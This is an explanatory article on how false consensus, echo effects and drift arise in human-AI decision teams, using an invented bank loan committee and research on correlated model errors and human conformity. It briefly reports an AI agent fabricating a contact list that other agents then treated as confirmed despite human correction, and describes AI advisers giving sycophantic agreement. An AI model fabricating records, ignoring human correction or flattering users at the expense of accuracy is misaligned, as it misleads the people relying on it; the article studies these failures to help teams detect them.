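# Detecting false consensus, echo effects and drift in human-AI teams

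## What false consensus, echo effects and drift are

A human-AI team is two or more people who make decisions together with help from one or more AI systems. The AI system usually advises the team by giving recommendations, arguments or summaries, and the people make the final decision. Many AI advisers are large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next, then trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people find useful. They build each answer from patterns in that training and from the text they are given, so they can argue fluently for a wrong conclusion as well as for a right one.

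Human-AI teams can go wrong without any member noticing. False consensus occurs when a team agrees on something false, or has much weaker grounds for agreeing than its agreement suggests. In an echo effect, the AI adviser or a colleague repeats a view that a member has expressed, and the team mistakes the repetition for independent confirmation. Drift is a change in a team's judgements or standards that happens in steps too small to notice. Open argument between members would normally warn a team that something was wrong, but in these cases there may be none. The obvious safeguard is periodic review, in which the team or outsiders examine past decisions and working habits. Whether such reviews would catch these failures depends on what traces the failures leave.

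Researchers have studied such teams less than the popularity of the phrase "human-AI teaming" suggests. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) classified 54 experiments from 53 papers and found that 34 papers paired one person with one AI system. Only seven put two people with one AI system, and six used more than three people. The AI system advised others in 32 of the experiments and managed others in two. A person working alone with an adviser can be misled but cannot form a false consensus with colleagues, so most of this literature is only indirectly relevant to false consensus. Some of the papers did not specify how long the team was meant to last, which anyone studying drift would need to know. It therefore matters whether a finding comes from individuals, human groups, groups of AI systems or mixed teams.

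### A loan committee

An invented example will help with the arithmetic. A four-person committee at a small bank decides on 50 business loan applications a month. An AI adviser reads each file first and writes a one-page summary with a recommendation to approve or decline. The members read the summary, discuss the application and vote. If they split two to two, they ask the applicant for more information. A decision is right if the committee approves a loan the borrower will repay or declines one the borrower would not have repaid. The committee learns most outcomes only about a year later, and it may never find out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

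For that year the members have little to go on except whether they agree with one another.

### Why agreement is normally good evidence

The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that, under two assumptions, a majority is more reliable than any of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes the result for a group choosing between two answers by majority vote. The first assumption is that each judge has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than one half. The second is that the judges are independent, so knowing whether one is right gives no information about whether another is. The probability that the majority is right then rises as the group grows (counting only odd-sized groups, which rule out ties) and approaches certainty.

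The judges behave like repeated tosses of one coin that is weighted towards the truth. Take five judges who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The group is right about 84% of the time, although no member does better than 70%. Three such judges would reach 78% and eleven 92%. If each judge were right less than half the time, adding judges would make the majority less accurate.

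The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the idea that very large groups become infallible and favors a milder reading of the wisdom of crowds, that larger groups tend to be more reliable. What happens in very large groups hardly matters for a committee of four, but the independence of its members matters a great deal. Judges who rely on the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes, so their extra votes add less reliability than votes from independent judges would.

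Suppose for now that the four committee members are independent and each is right on 70% of the files. All four will be right on 24% of files (0.7⁴) and all four will be wrong on 0.8% (0.3⁴). They will be unanimous on about one file in four, or 12 a month, and a unanimous verdict will be right about 97% of the time. A three-to-one majority will be right about 84% of the time.

Independent members of this accuracy would disagree on three files out of four. If the real committee disagreed on only one file in ten, many of the files might be easy, or the members might not be judging independently. The dissent deficit is how much less a group disagrees than independent judges of the same accuracy would, after allowing for easy cases.

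### What people mean by false consensus

In its simplest sense, false consensus is agreement on a wrong answer. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* for groups made up only of AI agents, which are language models with added software that lets them plan, act and observe the results in a loop. They write that it can happen because agents built on the same model make the same errors from the start, or because agents move towards the apparent group opinion during a discussion. People can reach false consensus in both ways too.

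Bad luck can also produce a wrong consensus. Even with a sound process, the independent committee above would be unanimously wrong on 0.4 files a month, or about one every ten weeks. A single unanimous mistake is therefore poor evidence of a faulty process.

Agreement can overstate the evidence for an answer even when the answer is right. If all four members adopted the AI adviser's recommendation, and the adviser were right 70% of the time, the committee would be unanimous on all 50 files and wrong on 15 of them. Anyone who assumed that the four members had judged independently, each with 70% accuracy, would expect a unanimous decision to be right 97% of the time. On the 35 files the committee got right, the outcomes would not show that its confidence had been too high. That matters when confidence affects what the committee does next, such as how large a loan it offers or whether it asks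 for a second set of accounts.

Echo effects inflate the apparent evidence in the same way. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025, one agent invented a contact list of 93 people while helping to organise an event. A second agent, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. This is a single case, involving a group of AI agents with people looking on, but it shows that even an empty file in a shared folder, created in response to a claim, can be mistaken for a second source.

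Social psychologists use a similar term, the "false-consensus effect", for something else, a person's tendency to overestimate how many others share their view. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The “False Consensus Effect”*, asked 80 Stanford undergraduates to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Forty-eight agreed and 32 refused. Those who agreed estimated on average that 62% of students would do the same, while those who refused estimated 33%. Since 60% had agreed, the willing students were close to the truth. The difference between the two groups' estimates shows the effect. It is a finding about individuals and does not require them to have reached any agreement with each other.

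In *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, Miller (2023) defines pluralistic ignorance as a situation in which group members systematically misjudge their peers' attitudes, feelings and private behaviour. An early survey by the psychologist Daniel Katz found that most white members of American student fraternities privately had no objection to admitting racial minorities, but voted to exclude them because each believed that most other members objected.

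Miller points out that a group can show both the false-consensus effect, in which people think that others are like them, and pluralistic ignorance, in which they think that others are different, at the same time. The two are different measurements. The false-consensus effect is a positive correlation between people's own positions and their estimates of other people's. Pluralistic ignorance is a difference between the group's average position and the average that its members perceive. Suppose the four committee members rate their private doubts about a loan at 5, 6, 6 and 7 out of 10, and guess their colleagues' doubts at 1, 2, 2 and 3. The more doubtful members guess higher, which is the false-consensus effect. The average guess is 2 while the average doubt is 6, which is pluralistic ignorance, and the committee may well approve a loan that all four members distrust.

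Silence is enough to produce false consensus. Students who are lost in a lecture see no raised hands and conclude that everyone else has understood. Company boards can behave similarly. James Westphal and Michael Bednar surveyed outside directors at more than 200 midsized public companies and found, as the Stanford Social Innovation Review reports, that when a company was doing badly, these directors tended to keep their doubts to themselves if nobody else was voicing concern. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) provides a little evidence from teams that include an AI as well as people. In its experiment, 48 people worked in 12 online groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" whose bonus supposedly depended on the seniors. The juniors reported feeling safer to speak when a language model posted counterarguments after every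 eight messages than they did without it. The tasks lasted 20 minutes each and the main measures were questionnaires, so the experiment is better evidence of how free members felt to disagree than of whether their decisions improved.

Pluralistic ignorance is also part of the better-known theory of groupthink. In the early 1970s, the psychologist Irving Janis proposed that small, cohesive groups of competent people can make poor decisions because of groupthink. One symptom is the illusion of unanimity, the mistaken belief that everyone else agrees with the decision. The theory as a whole has weak experimental support. An overview from EBSCO, a publisher of research databases, cites a 1998 review by Turner and Pratkanis, who argued that no research had supported Janis's original model. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, complains that textbooks and the press nevertheless present the theory as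 established fact. One of Janis's central claims was that cohesion contributes to groupthink, but Westphal and Bednar found that directors were most likely to stay silent on boards with few friendships and large demographic differences.

Research on pluralistic ignorance separately supports the idea of an illusion of unanimity, so the idea can be kept even if the rest of groupthink theory is rejected. Detecting the illusion requires knowing what members thought before they heard one another. This is one reason to record each member's initial judgement, meaning an answer and a level of confidence, before that member sees the AI adviser's recommendation or a colleague's view.

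### Five ways to mislead the committee

Suppose a bakery applies for a loan. The AI adviser mistakes a one-off grant for sales, and its summary describes the bakery's income as growing. All four members work from the summary and vote to approve. The minutes record four judgements, but all of them depend on a single reading of the accounts. Errors are correlated when advisers or members make mistakes on the same cases more often than independent judges would, and a shared source can easily cause this.

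Now suppose the newest member did read the accounts and noticed the grant. By the time her turn comes, the AI adviser and two colleagues have supported approval. She concludes that she must have misread the page, and the vote is again four to nil. This time one member had the right answer, but the committee missed it because she yielded to the majority.

A haulage firm applies next. One member has heard that its largest customer is leaving, another knows that its rent is about to double, and a third knows that the owner has borrowed heavily elsewhere. No single one of these facts would justify rejecting the application, but all three together would. The members discuss only the summary, which everyone has read, so nobody combines the three facts. This is what psychologists call a hidden profile, a task in which the group can find the best option only by combining facts that different members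 hold privately.

A feedback loop can start from a hunch. A committee member likes the look of a restaurant's application and tells the AI adviser so. The adviser replies with four reasons to approve. This may be sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or validate a user at the expense of accuracy. The member adds the reasons to the file. A colleague who wants a second opinion asks the same adviser, which can now draw on those notes, and gets much the same answer. At the meeting, the committee seems to have a member's opinion, a written analysis and a colleague's check, but all three come from the original hunch.

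Drift can occur without a mistake on any particular file. In January the committee wants an applicant's income to be at least 1.50 times the loan repayments. In February it accepts 1.47 from a business that is otherwise sound, and in March it compares new applications with that one. If the standard slips by 0.03 every month, it will be 1.14 by the following January, a level that all four members would have refused a year earlier. Reid and colleagues describe a similar process among AI agents, whose shared vocabulary and conventions gradually lose touch with the facts, and note that it has no initial error or point of decision. The loan committee can at least check its decisions against repayment records, but it will have decided about 600 more applications by the time it learns how February's loans turned out.

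## Why agreement from a shared source is weak evidence

The committee approved the bakery's loan because all four members relied on a summary with one misread line. Each could have reasoned carefully from that summary, without pressure from the others, and still made the same mistake.

Members can share mistakes without reading the same document. Suppose each member asks the AI adviser about the bakery in private. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the four replies will differ in wording and sometimes in verdict. But they all come from one model with the same training, and if that model tends to mistake grants for sales, most of the replies will contain the error. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that repeated answers from one model to one fixed question can behave like independent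 draws. That independence does not help when the model is usually wrong on the question. A model that misreads the bakery's file 60% of the time will produce a wrong majority about 75% of the time when asked eleven times.

Asking different AI systems should help if they fail on different files, but systems trained on similar text with similar methods may fail on the same ones.

### How many opinions a committee has

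For averaged estimates there is a simple formula for what shared errors cost. Suppose n members each estimate the bakery's yearly income and the committee takes the average. Each member's error has variance σ², a measure of its typical squared size, and the correlation between any two members' errors is ρ. A ρ of 0 means that one member's error gives no hint of another's, and a ρ of 1 means that the errors are identical. The variance of the average combines n variances with n(n−1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

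(nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ²) / n² = σ²(1 + (n−1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

This m is the effective number of opinions. Four members whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 4/2.5, or 1.6, independent members. Enlarging the committee to twenty raises this only to 1.9, and no number of members can raise it above 1/ρ, which here is 2. The formula uses the correlation between members' errors, not their answers, because members can also agree by being right, as when they all say that a supermarket earns more than a kiosk.

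Suppose the committee has improved, so that each of its four members is now right on 80% of files. If the members are independent, all four are right on 41% of files (0.8⁴ = 0.4096) and all four are wrong on 0.16% (0.2⁴ = 0.0016), so a unanimous verdict is right 99.6% of the time.

Now suppose that on half the files, chosen without regard to difficulty, all four members copy an AI adviser that is also right 80% of the time. On the other half they judge independently as before.

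Unanimous: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4112 = 0.7056

Unanimous and right: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4096 = 0.6048

When the copying committee is unanimous, it is right 0.6048/0.7056 of the time, or 86%. On 50 files a month, it would be unanimously wrong five times a month, compared with about once a year for the independent committee. Its members would also see much more agreement than the independent committee's members would.

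Copying can still be sensible if the adviser is accurate enough. With an AI adviser that is right 95% of the time, the same committee would make fewer mistakes overall, and its unanimous verdicts would be right 96% of the time. But on the files where everyone copied, the four votes would add no information to the adviser's recommendation.

### What unanimity and dissent can reveal

If shared errors produce too much agreement, it helps to know how much disagreement a healthy group should show. Sasahara and colleagues calculate how often a panel of independent advisers would look divided to the person consulting it. They count "visible dissent" only when there are at least two votes on each side, because a single adviser's error is enough to explain a lone dissenter. With K advisers (four or more) who are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, the chance of visible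 dissent is

1 − qᴷ⁻¹(Kp + q) − pᴷ⁻¹(Kq + p)

The first term subtracted is the chance that at most one adviser is right, and the second is the chance that at most one is wrong. With twenty advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right on more than 99.999% of questions, yet the advisers look divided on 61% of them.

As a panel of independent advisers grows, a correct majority and visible dissent both become nearly certain, but at different rates. If each of K advisers is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, the chance of unanimity shrinks roughly as pᴷ and the chance of a wrong majority roughly as (2√(pq))ᴷ. These rates are equal when p is 80%. Below that, a large enough panel is divided more often than its majority is right. The crossover comes at 14 advisers if each is right 70% of the time, and at six if each is right 60% of the time. A divided panel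 is therefore often working as it should.

In a committee of four, only a two-two tie counts as visible dissent. Four independent members who are each right 80% of the time would tie on 15% of files, or about eight a month. They would split three to one on another 44%, which this definition leaves out. A small team would do better to count every disagreement, and with members like these it should expect one on 59% of files.

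None of these figures shows which side is right. Swapping p and q leaves the formula unchanged, so four members who were each right only 20% of the time would tie, split and agree as often as four who were each right 80% of the time. They too would be unanimous on 41% of files, but 99.6% of those verdicts would be wrong. The only way to distinguish the two committees is to check their verdicts against outcomes.

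The pattern of votes can still hint at whether advisers are independent. Sasahara and colleagues introduce the dissent deficit for this purpose, and adjust the expected disagreement for unequal advisers and easy questions. The committee that copies on half its files disagrees on only 29% of all its files, half the expected rate.

Easy files can produce nearly the same shortfall in disagreement. Suppose 30 of the month's 50 files are so clear that every member gets them right, and each member independently has a 50% chance of being right on each of the other 20. Each member is still right 80% of the time. Without any copying, the four members would disagree on 35% of files, and their unanimous verdicts would be right 96% of the time, compared with 86% for the copying committee. A team therefore needs some idea of how hard each file was to estimate the deficit from its own records.

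Sasahara and colleagues tried the measure on simulated panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. Panels of independent advisers divided on 95% of questions. When the advisers' underlying scores had a correlation of 0.5, panels divided on 63%, about as often as six or seven independent advisers would. All 14 correlated advisers were wrong on about one question in 66, compared with one in 20 million for independent advisers. The simulation tested only one kind of correlation, and nobody has validated the measure on real panels.

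Dependence can also increase disagreement. Suppose two committee members copy one AI adviser, the other two copy a second, and the two advisers are independent and right 80% of the time. The committee would tie on 32% of files, about twice as often as four independent members would. Sasahara and colleagues give a similar counterexample and conclude that disagreement above or below the expected rate can be evidence of dependence. A normal rate of disagreement therefore doesn't prove that a team's members are independent.

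### The paradox of unanimity

More agreeing judges can even weaken a case. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models a police line-up in which several witnesses all pick the suspect. In a fair line-up, a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In one line-up out of a hundred, something makes the suspect stand out, and witnesses pick him 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. Guilt and innocence are equally likely before any witness speaks.

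With these figures, three unanimous witnesses raise the probability of guilt to about 94%, but ten leave it at only about 59%. Ten witnesses out of ten would pick a guilty suspect about once in 700 fair line-ups, whereas they would all pick the same suspect in about one in three biased line-ups. Ten unanimous identifications are therefore mostly a sign of bias, and identifications from a biased line-up are not evidence of guilt. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Researchers call this the paradox of unanimity.

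Gunn and colleagues connect this result with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if every judge voted for death. Ordinary capital cases had 23 judges. In the line-up model, the probability of guilt would be barely above one half if 23 witnesses all identified the same suspect.

The paradox is much milder in a small committee of fairly accurate members. Suppose the loan committee copies its AI adviser on only 1% of files. A unanimous vote of four is still right 99% of the time. With 23 members, the figure would be 87%, because 23 people who are each right 80% of the time would hardly ever all agree without copying. Unanimity among four members is therefore not suspicious in itself, and the risk depends on how often they copy.

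### How often AI models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models, answering multiple-choice questions separately, chose the same wrong answer. Accurate models will agree on many right answers anyway, so the study included only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard with more answer options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

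Getting AI advice from a second company removes only a little of this overlap. Models from the same company agreed 2 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 7 points more often on the second, where models with the same basic architecture agreed 8 points more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies and architectures. The questions themselves may explain part of this, since many of the questions that accurate models still miss will have a tempting wrong option, and a few may have a mistake in the answer key.

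The overlap makes it less useful to have a second AI check the first. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of weaker models, it overstated their accuracy because it marked shared mistakes as correct. Reviewers who used a similar model to audit the committee's decisions would have the same problem. The researchers also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each chose a language model at random to rank applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Similarly, a rejected bakery that tries other banks might be rejected again if their AI advisers make the same mistakes as the first bank's.

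More recent models show the same tendency. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. Fifteen independent models would reach about 95% by majority vote even if each were right only 70% of the time. Sasahara and colleagues cite an audit by Kohli (2026) in which nine leading AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. In the formula for averaged estimates, that would correspond to an error correlation of about 0.44.

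Models can also converge without exchanging any information. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), AI judges gave verdicts on 280 candidate answers, then reconsidered them without seeing one another's views. Unanimity rose from 43.2% to 83.6%, which was most of the increase seen with a round of debate. Anyone who saw only the second verdicts could easily have credited the agreement to good arguments.

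All these results come from AI systems working without people, mostly on questions with a fixed list of answers. They show that several AI advisers can amount to far fewer independent opinions than their number suggests. A team of people who consult them might do better, because people can reject advice.

### When people share an AI adviser

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this with 336 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital who were new to reading lung scans. After a lecture and a workshop on ten example cases, each trainee classified the same 30 scans as malignant or benign. The researchers randomly assigned trainees to have AI help during the workshop, the diagnoses, both or neither. The AI system classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly.

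The trainees worked alone. The researchers then simulated every possible committee of three within each condition, using majority votes. They compared the committees' accuracy with what the same trainees would have achieved if their errors had been independent.

| AI help | Average trainee | Committee of three | If errors were independent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 points |
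| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 points |
| Diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 points |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 points |

Sharing an AI adviser does not always make people's errors more alike. When trainees used one during diagnosis, the gap between the improvement voting delivered and the improvement independent errors would have allowed shrank by more than half. Higher accuracy leaves less room for a gap, but that does not explain the result, because voting also delivered a larger share of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. The share rose from about a third without AI help (2.7 points out of 7.8) to about three quarters with AI help during diagnosis (7.1 out of 9.4).

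Two details make this less surprising. Trainees who had AI help only during diagnosis disagreed with the system on two thirds of the scans it misjudged, but on fewer than a quarter of those it got right, so they were not simply copying it. People who had never seen the system already shared many errors, probably because they had attended the same lecture and found the same scans hard. A tool that makes different mistakes from its users can correct errors they would otherwise have shared.

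The gap was slightly wider when trainees had AI help only in the workshop, as one might expect if they learned the same habits from the same annotated examples. This finding is less secure because He and colleagues tested the difference by drawing thousands of committees from the same 84 people in each condition, which cannot show whether another 84 people would behave the same way. In a second study of 240 trainees, those who had AI help on the first 15 scans had a gap of 2.6 points on the next 15, which they diagnosed unaided, compared with 5.2 points for those who never had help.

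The experiment tested individuals whose votes someone else combined, so it cannot show what happens when colleagues talk. Its conditions also favoured independent thought, because the full scan stayed in view beside the AI system's estimate and the most accurate trainees won a cash prize. The loan committee, by contrast, reads a summary instead of the accounts, which makes it much harder for a member to notice when the AI adviser is wrong.

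### Whether people discount repeated sources

Shared errors do more damage when people give too much weight to agreement from one source. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested whether people do this by having 240 people read invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same set, except all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read one optimistic and one pessimistic article. Readers then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the economy would improve. Compared with the third group, agreement was 15 points higher in the first group and 13 points higher in the second. Most readers could identify the experts they had read about, so failing to notice the repetition does not explain the result.

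These readers may have reasonably assumed that an expert chosen by four journalists is the best one to ask. In another experiment, however, half the participants said beforehand that separate sources would be more believable, and Yousif and colleagues still found no significant difference between the two kinds of consensus among them. With about 40 people in each group, that test could have missed a modest difference. People did give repetition less weight when the claim was that a bear had appeared on a school campus. Four reports from one eyewitness counted for 19 points less than reports from four eyewitnesses, and barely more than a single report. A loan recommendation seems closer to an economic forecast than to a bear sighting, since nobody can directly see whether a borrower will repay.

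Later work qualified the finding but did not overturn it. *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022), from the University of New South Wales, describes how a team there replicated the effect and asked whether people assume that different experts share data or methods anyway. Independent sources were more persuasive, but only when the experimenters strongly emphasised their independence. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025), 78 people judged 60 real claims from mock social-media posts. Most were insensitive to whether a consensus was independent, and only 23% consistently preferred an independent one.

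The number of repetitions matters too. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed people up to ten posts supporting a claim about genetically modified crops. After four posts, one repeated expert had raised confidence about as much as four different experts. After that, only new experts raised it further. A committee of four would rarely hear enough repetition to show this difference.

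Economists study this problem under the name "correlation neglect", the tendency to treat overlapping information as if it were independent. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid participants to estimate a number from four computer signals. In one round the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best estimate was their average, 7.75. Some participants saw those signals directly. Others saw four messages: the first signal, 12, and its average with each of the other three, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. They knew how the messages were made, so they could have worked out the original signals. Anyone who averaged the four messages instead would have answered 9.88, giving the first signal five eighths of the weight rather than a quarter. A loan committee would overweight its AI adviser in the same way if each member blended the adviser's reading with their own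 before the committee pooled its views.

Most participants either corrected for the overlap fully or hardly at all. The neglect nearly vanished when they had only two pieces of information to combine, and also when they worked with both overlapping and separate signals, which drew attention to the difference. Many people could evidently do the arithmetic once they saw the problem, which is encouraging for a team willing to record where each opinion came from. People can also make the opposite error. Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, found that people overvalued moderately or strongly correlated signals but undervalued weakly correlated ones. A blanket warning to distrust agreement could therefore lead a team to discard good evidence.

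Groups do not reliably correct this neglect. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments by Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2026) in which small groups, like individuals, often treated correlated signals as independent. They also cite two studies of people who received advice from more than one AI system. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) found that a single dissenting AI adviser made people conform less, while wider disagreement confused them. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) found that a second opinion helped people rely on an AI system appropriately only if it did not disagree too often when the system was right. A team that adds advisers to get more dissent would also have to learn when to ignore that dissent.

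## How people and AI systems give way to an apparent majority

The newest member of the loan committee noticed that the bakery's summary counted a grant as sales, but she voted to approve the loan. She may have decided that the AI adviser and two colleagues were more likely to be right than she was, which psychologists call informational influence. Or she may have still thought the summary was wrong but not wanted to be the only person objecting, which they call normative influence. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard drew this distinction in 1955.

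The minutes would be the same in both cases. But if a colleague asked her in private after the meeting, she would defend the loan in the first case and admit her doubts in the second. A secret ballot can reveal doubts that members are hiding, but doubts they have already dropped would show up only in their initial judgements.

### Asch's experiments

Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s are the best-known evidence of normative influence. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes a version in which one real participant sat in a row with seven actors, and each person picked which of three lines was as long as a fourth. On most trials, the actors all gave the same wrong answer. The question was easy, so participants had little reason to think that the others could see the lines better.

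Asch also varied the number of actors. Participants gave wrong answers 2.8% of the time against one actor, 12.8% against two and 33.3% against three, which is the size of the majority a lone dissenter faces on a committee of four. Larger majorities had little further effect.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) cites Asch's finding that conformity fell from about 32% to 5.5% when one other person gave the right answer. It also cites a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, in which people went along with an obviously wrong answer 58% of the time when it came from their own group and 8% of the time when it came from an opposing one. The answer was equally wrong in both cases, which suggests that people were responding to more than the evidence.

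Some dissenters reduce conformity more than others. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) describes a 1969 experiment by Allen and Levine. A partner who gave the participant's own answer reduced conformity on every type of question, while a dissenter with a more extreme answer reduced it on only some. A colleague who objects to every loan may therefore do less to help the newest member resist the majority than one who has also read the bakery's accounts.

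### When giving way is reasonable

Informational influence is often sensible. Suppose that approving and declining are equally likely to be right, that each of the four members is right on 80% of files, and that one member disagrees with the other three. If all four judged independently, the probabilities of this pattern are:

If the three are right: 0.2 × 0.8³ = 0.1024

If the one is right: 0.8 × 0.2³ = 0.0064

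The majority is 16 times as likely to be right, so the lone member should usually give way.

Suppose instead that the three all copied one AI adviser, which is also right 80% of the time, so their votes count as one. The probabilities become 0.2 × 0.8 and 0.8 × 0.2, which are equal, and the lone member has no reason to give way. The newest member mistakenly counted her colleagues' votes as separate evidence. She had even more reason to keep her view than the lone member in this example, because she had read the accounts and her colleagues had read only the summary.

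### When several AI advisers agree

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people respond to panels of AI advisers in an online experiment with 348 participants in Japan. Such panels might be expected to exert only informational influence, because people don't meet the advisers face to face. Each participant worked alone on 50 cases of one kind, predicting whether a person in 1990s American census data earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet a partner again.

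Participants recorded a prediction and their confidence in it, then read the advice and answered again. The advisers were decision trees, which are simple programs that reach a prediction by checking one feature of a case after another. Every tree was right on 35 of the 50 cases (70%), but different trees failed on different cases. A language model turned the main factors behind each prediction into a short written explanation.

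To compare panel sizes, 260 of the participants were shown one, three or five advisers. Before seeing any advice, people were right 64% of the time on average. On the income task, final accuracy was about 74% with three advisers and 71% with one. On the dating task, the medians were 68% and 64%. The difference on the recidivism task was not significant. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any of the three tasks.

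The number of advisers mattered less than whether they agreed. This table shows what happened in the three-adviser panels when a participant's first answer differed from the panel's majority:

| Task | Kept a right answer, panel unanimous | Kept a right answer, panel split | Switched to the right answer, panel unanimous | Switched to the right answer, panel split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
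| Recidivism | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

A unanimous panel was more persuasive than a split one, whether it was right or wrong. On the income task, people who had the right answer kept it 21% of the time when the panel was unanimously wrong, but 60% of the time when one adviser disagreed with the others. When the panel was right, people corrected 90% of their own mistakes if it was unanimous, compared with 46% if it was split.

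Participants had good reason for much of this deference, given what they could know. If the trees had erred independently, then when all three disagreed with a person who is right 64% of the time, the trees would be right about 88% of the time. If two of the three disagreed with that person, the majority would be right only 57% of the time. But the trees all learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared some errors, and a unanimous panel would then be right less than 88% of the time.

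The comparison between unanimous and split panels also has a weakness, because Tsuchiya and Baba randomly assigned the number of advisers but let agreement vary naturally from case to case. A profile that misleads all three trees is probably misleading to people too, so some of those who abandoned a right answer may have held it only weakly. Some of the difference between 21% and 60% is therefore due to the cases rather than the dissenting adviser.

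With five advisers, people improved on their first answers when four agreed and one disagreed, but not when the advisers split three to two. By the arithmetic above, a three-two majority of independent advisers provides no more evidence than a single adviser, yet participants had to read five explanations. Their confidence fell after three-two splits on the income and recidivism tasks, and rose after unanimous advice on every task, with panels of three and of five.

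Whether participants felt social pressure is less clear. One wrote of feeling obliged to go along once the AI advisers had formed a majority, while others said they treated the majority as a kind of statistical signal. Tsuchiya and Baba correlated how often people switched with how much pressure they reported and with how intelligent they thought the AI advisers were. Across the three tasks and three panel sizes, three of the 18 correlations were significant, when about one would be expected by chance. In the other part of the experiment, 88 people saw three advisers with human faces, names and a conversational tone. They relied on the advice no more than people who saw plain advisers.

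The experiment tested individuals for less than an hour, and its advisers could not answer questions or adapt to what a participant had said. It shows how an agreeing panel might sway each member of a committee before a meeting, but not how the members would then influence one another.

### Groups with one AI adviser

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups with individuals. Its 326 participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with advice from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program that American courts had used. Ninety-three people worked alone, and the other 233 formed 92 groups of two or three, which discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

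Groups followed the AI system more often than individuals did. They accepted its advice 68% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 53% for individuals, and 76% of the time when it was right, compared with 63%. Accuracy was about the same, at 58% for groups and 55% for individuals. COMPAS was right on only 57% of the cases in the pool, so there was little to gain by following it more often.

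Adding up individual opinions would not produce such a large difference. If three people each independently followed wrong advice 53% of the time, a majority of them would follow it about 55% of the time. The discussion, or the requirement to agree, probably accounts for much of the rest. In the chat logs, some groups used the AI system as a tiebreaker when members could not persuade each other, which may explain part of the difference. One participant wrote "let's just go with the machine".

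A tiebreaking adviser makes false consensus especially hard to detect, because the record shows a unanimous decision on the files where members disagreed most. The loan committee's own rule, which sends tied cases back to the applicant for more information, at least keeps that disagreement visible.

Groups that correctly rejected the AI system's advice were more confident than individuals who did so, averaging 4.1 on a five-point scale compared with 3.8, so groups were not simply more passive. Groups whose members approached the task in more varied ways followed the advice less, but they were no more accurate.

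In this early experiment, the adviser gave a prediction without reasons. A current language model can argue for its recommendation and answer objections, which could make a group either more deferential or better at finding mistakes. The newer experiment by Lee and colleagues mainly measured how free people felt to disagree, so it cannot show whether groups still follow wrong advice more often than individuals do.

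### How AI models respond to a majority

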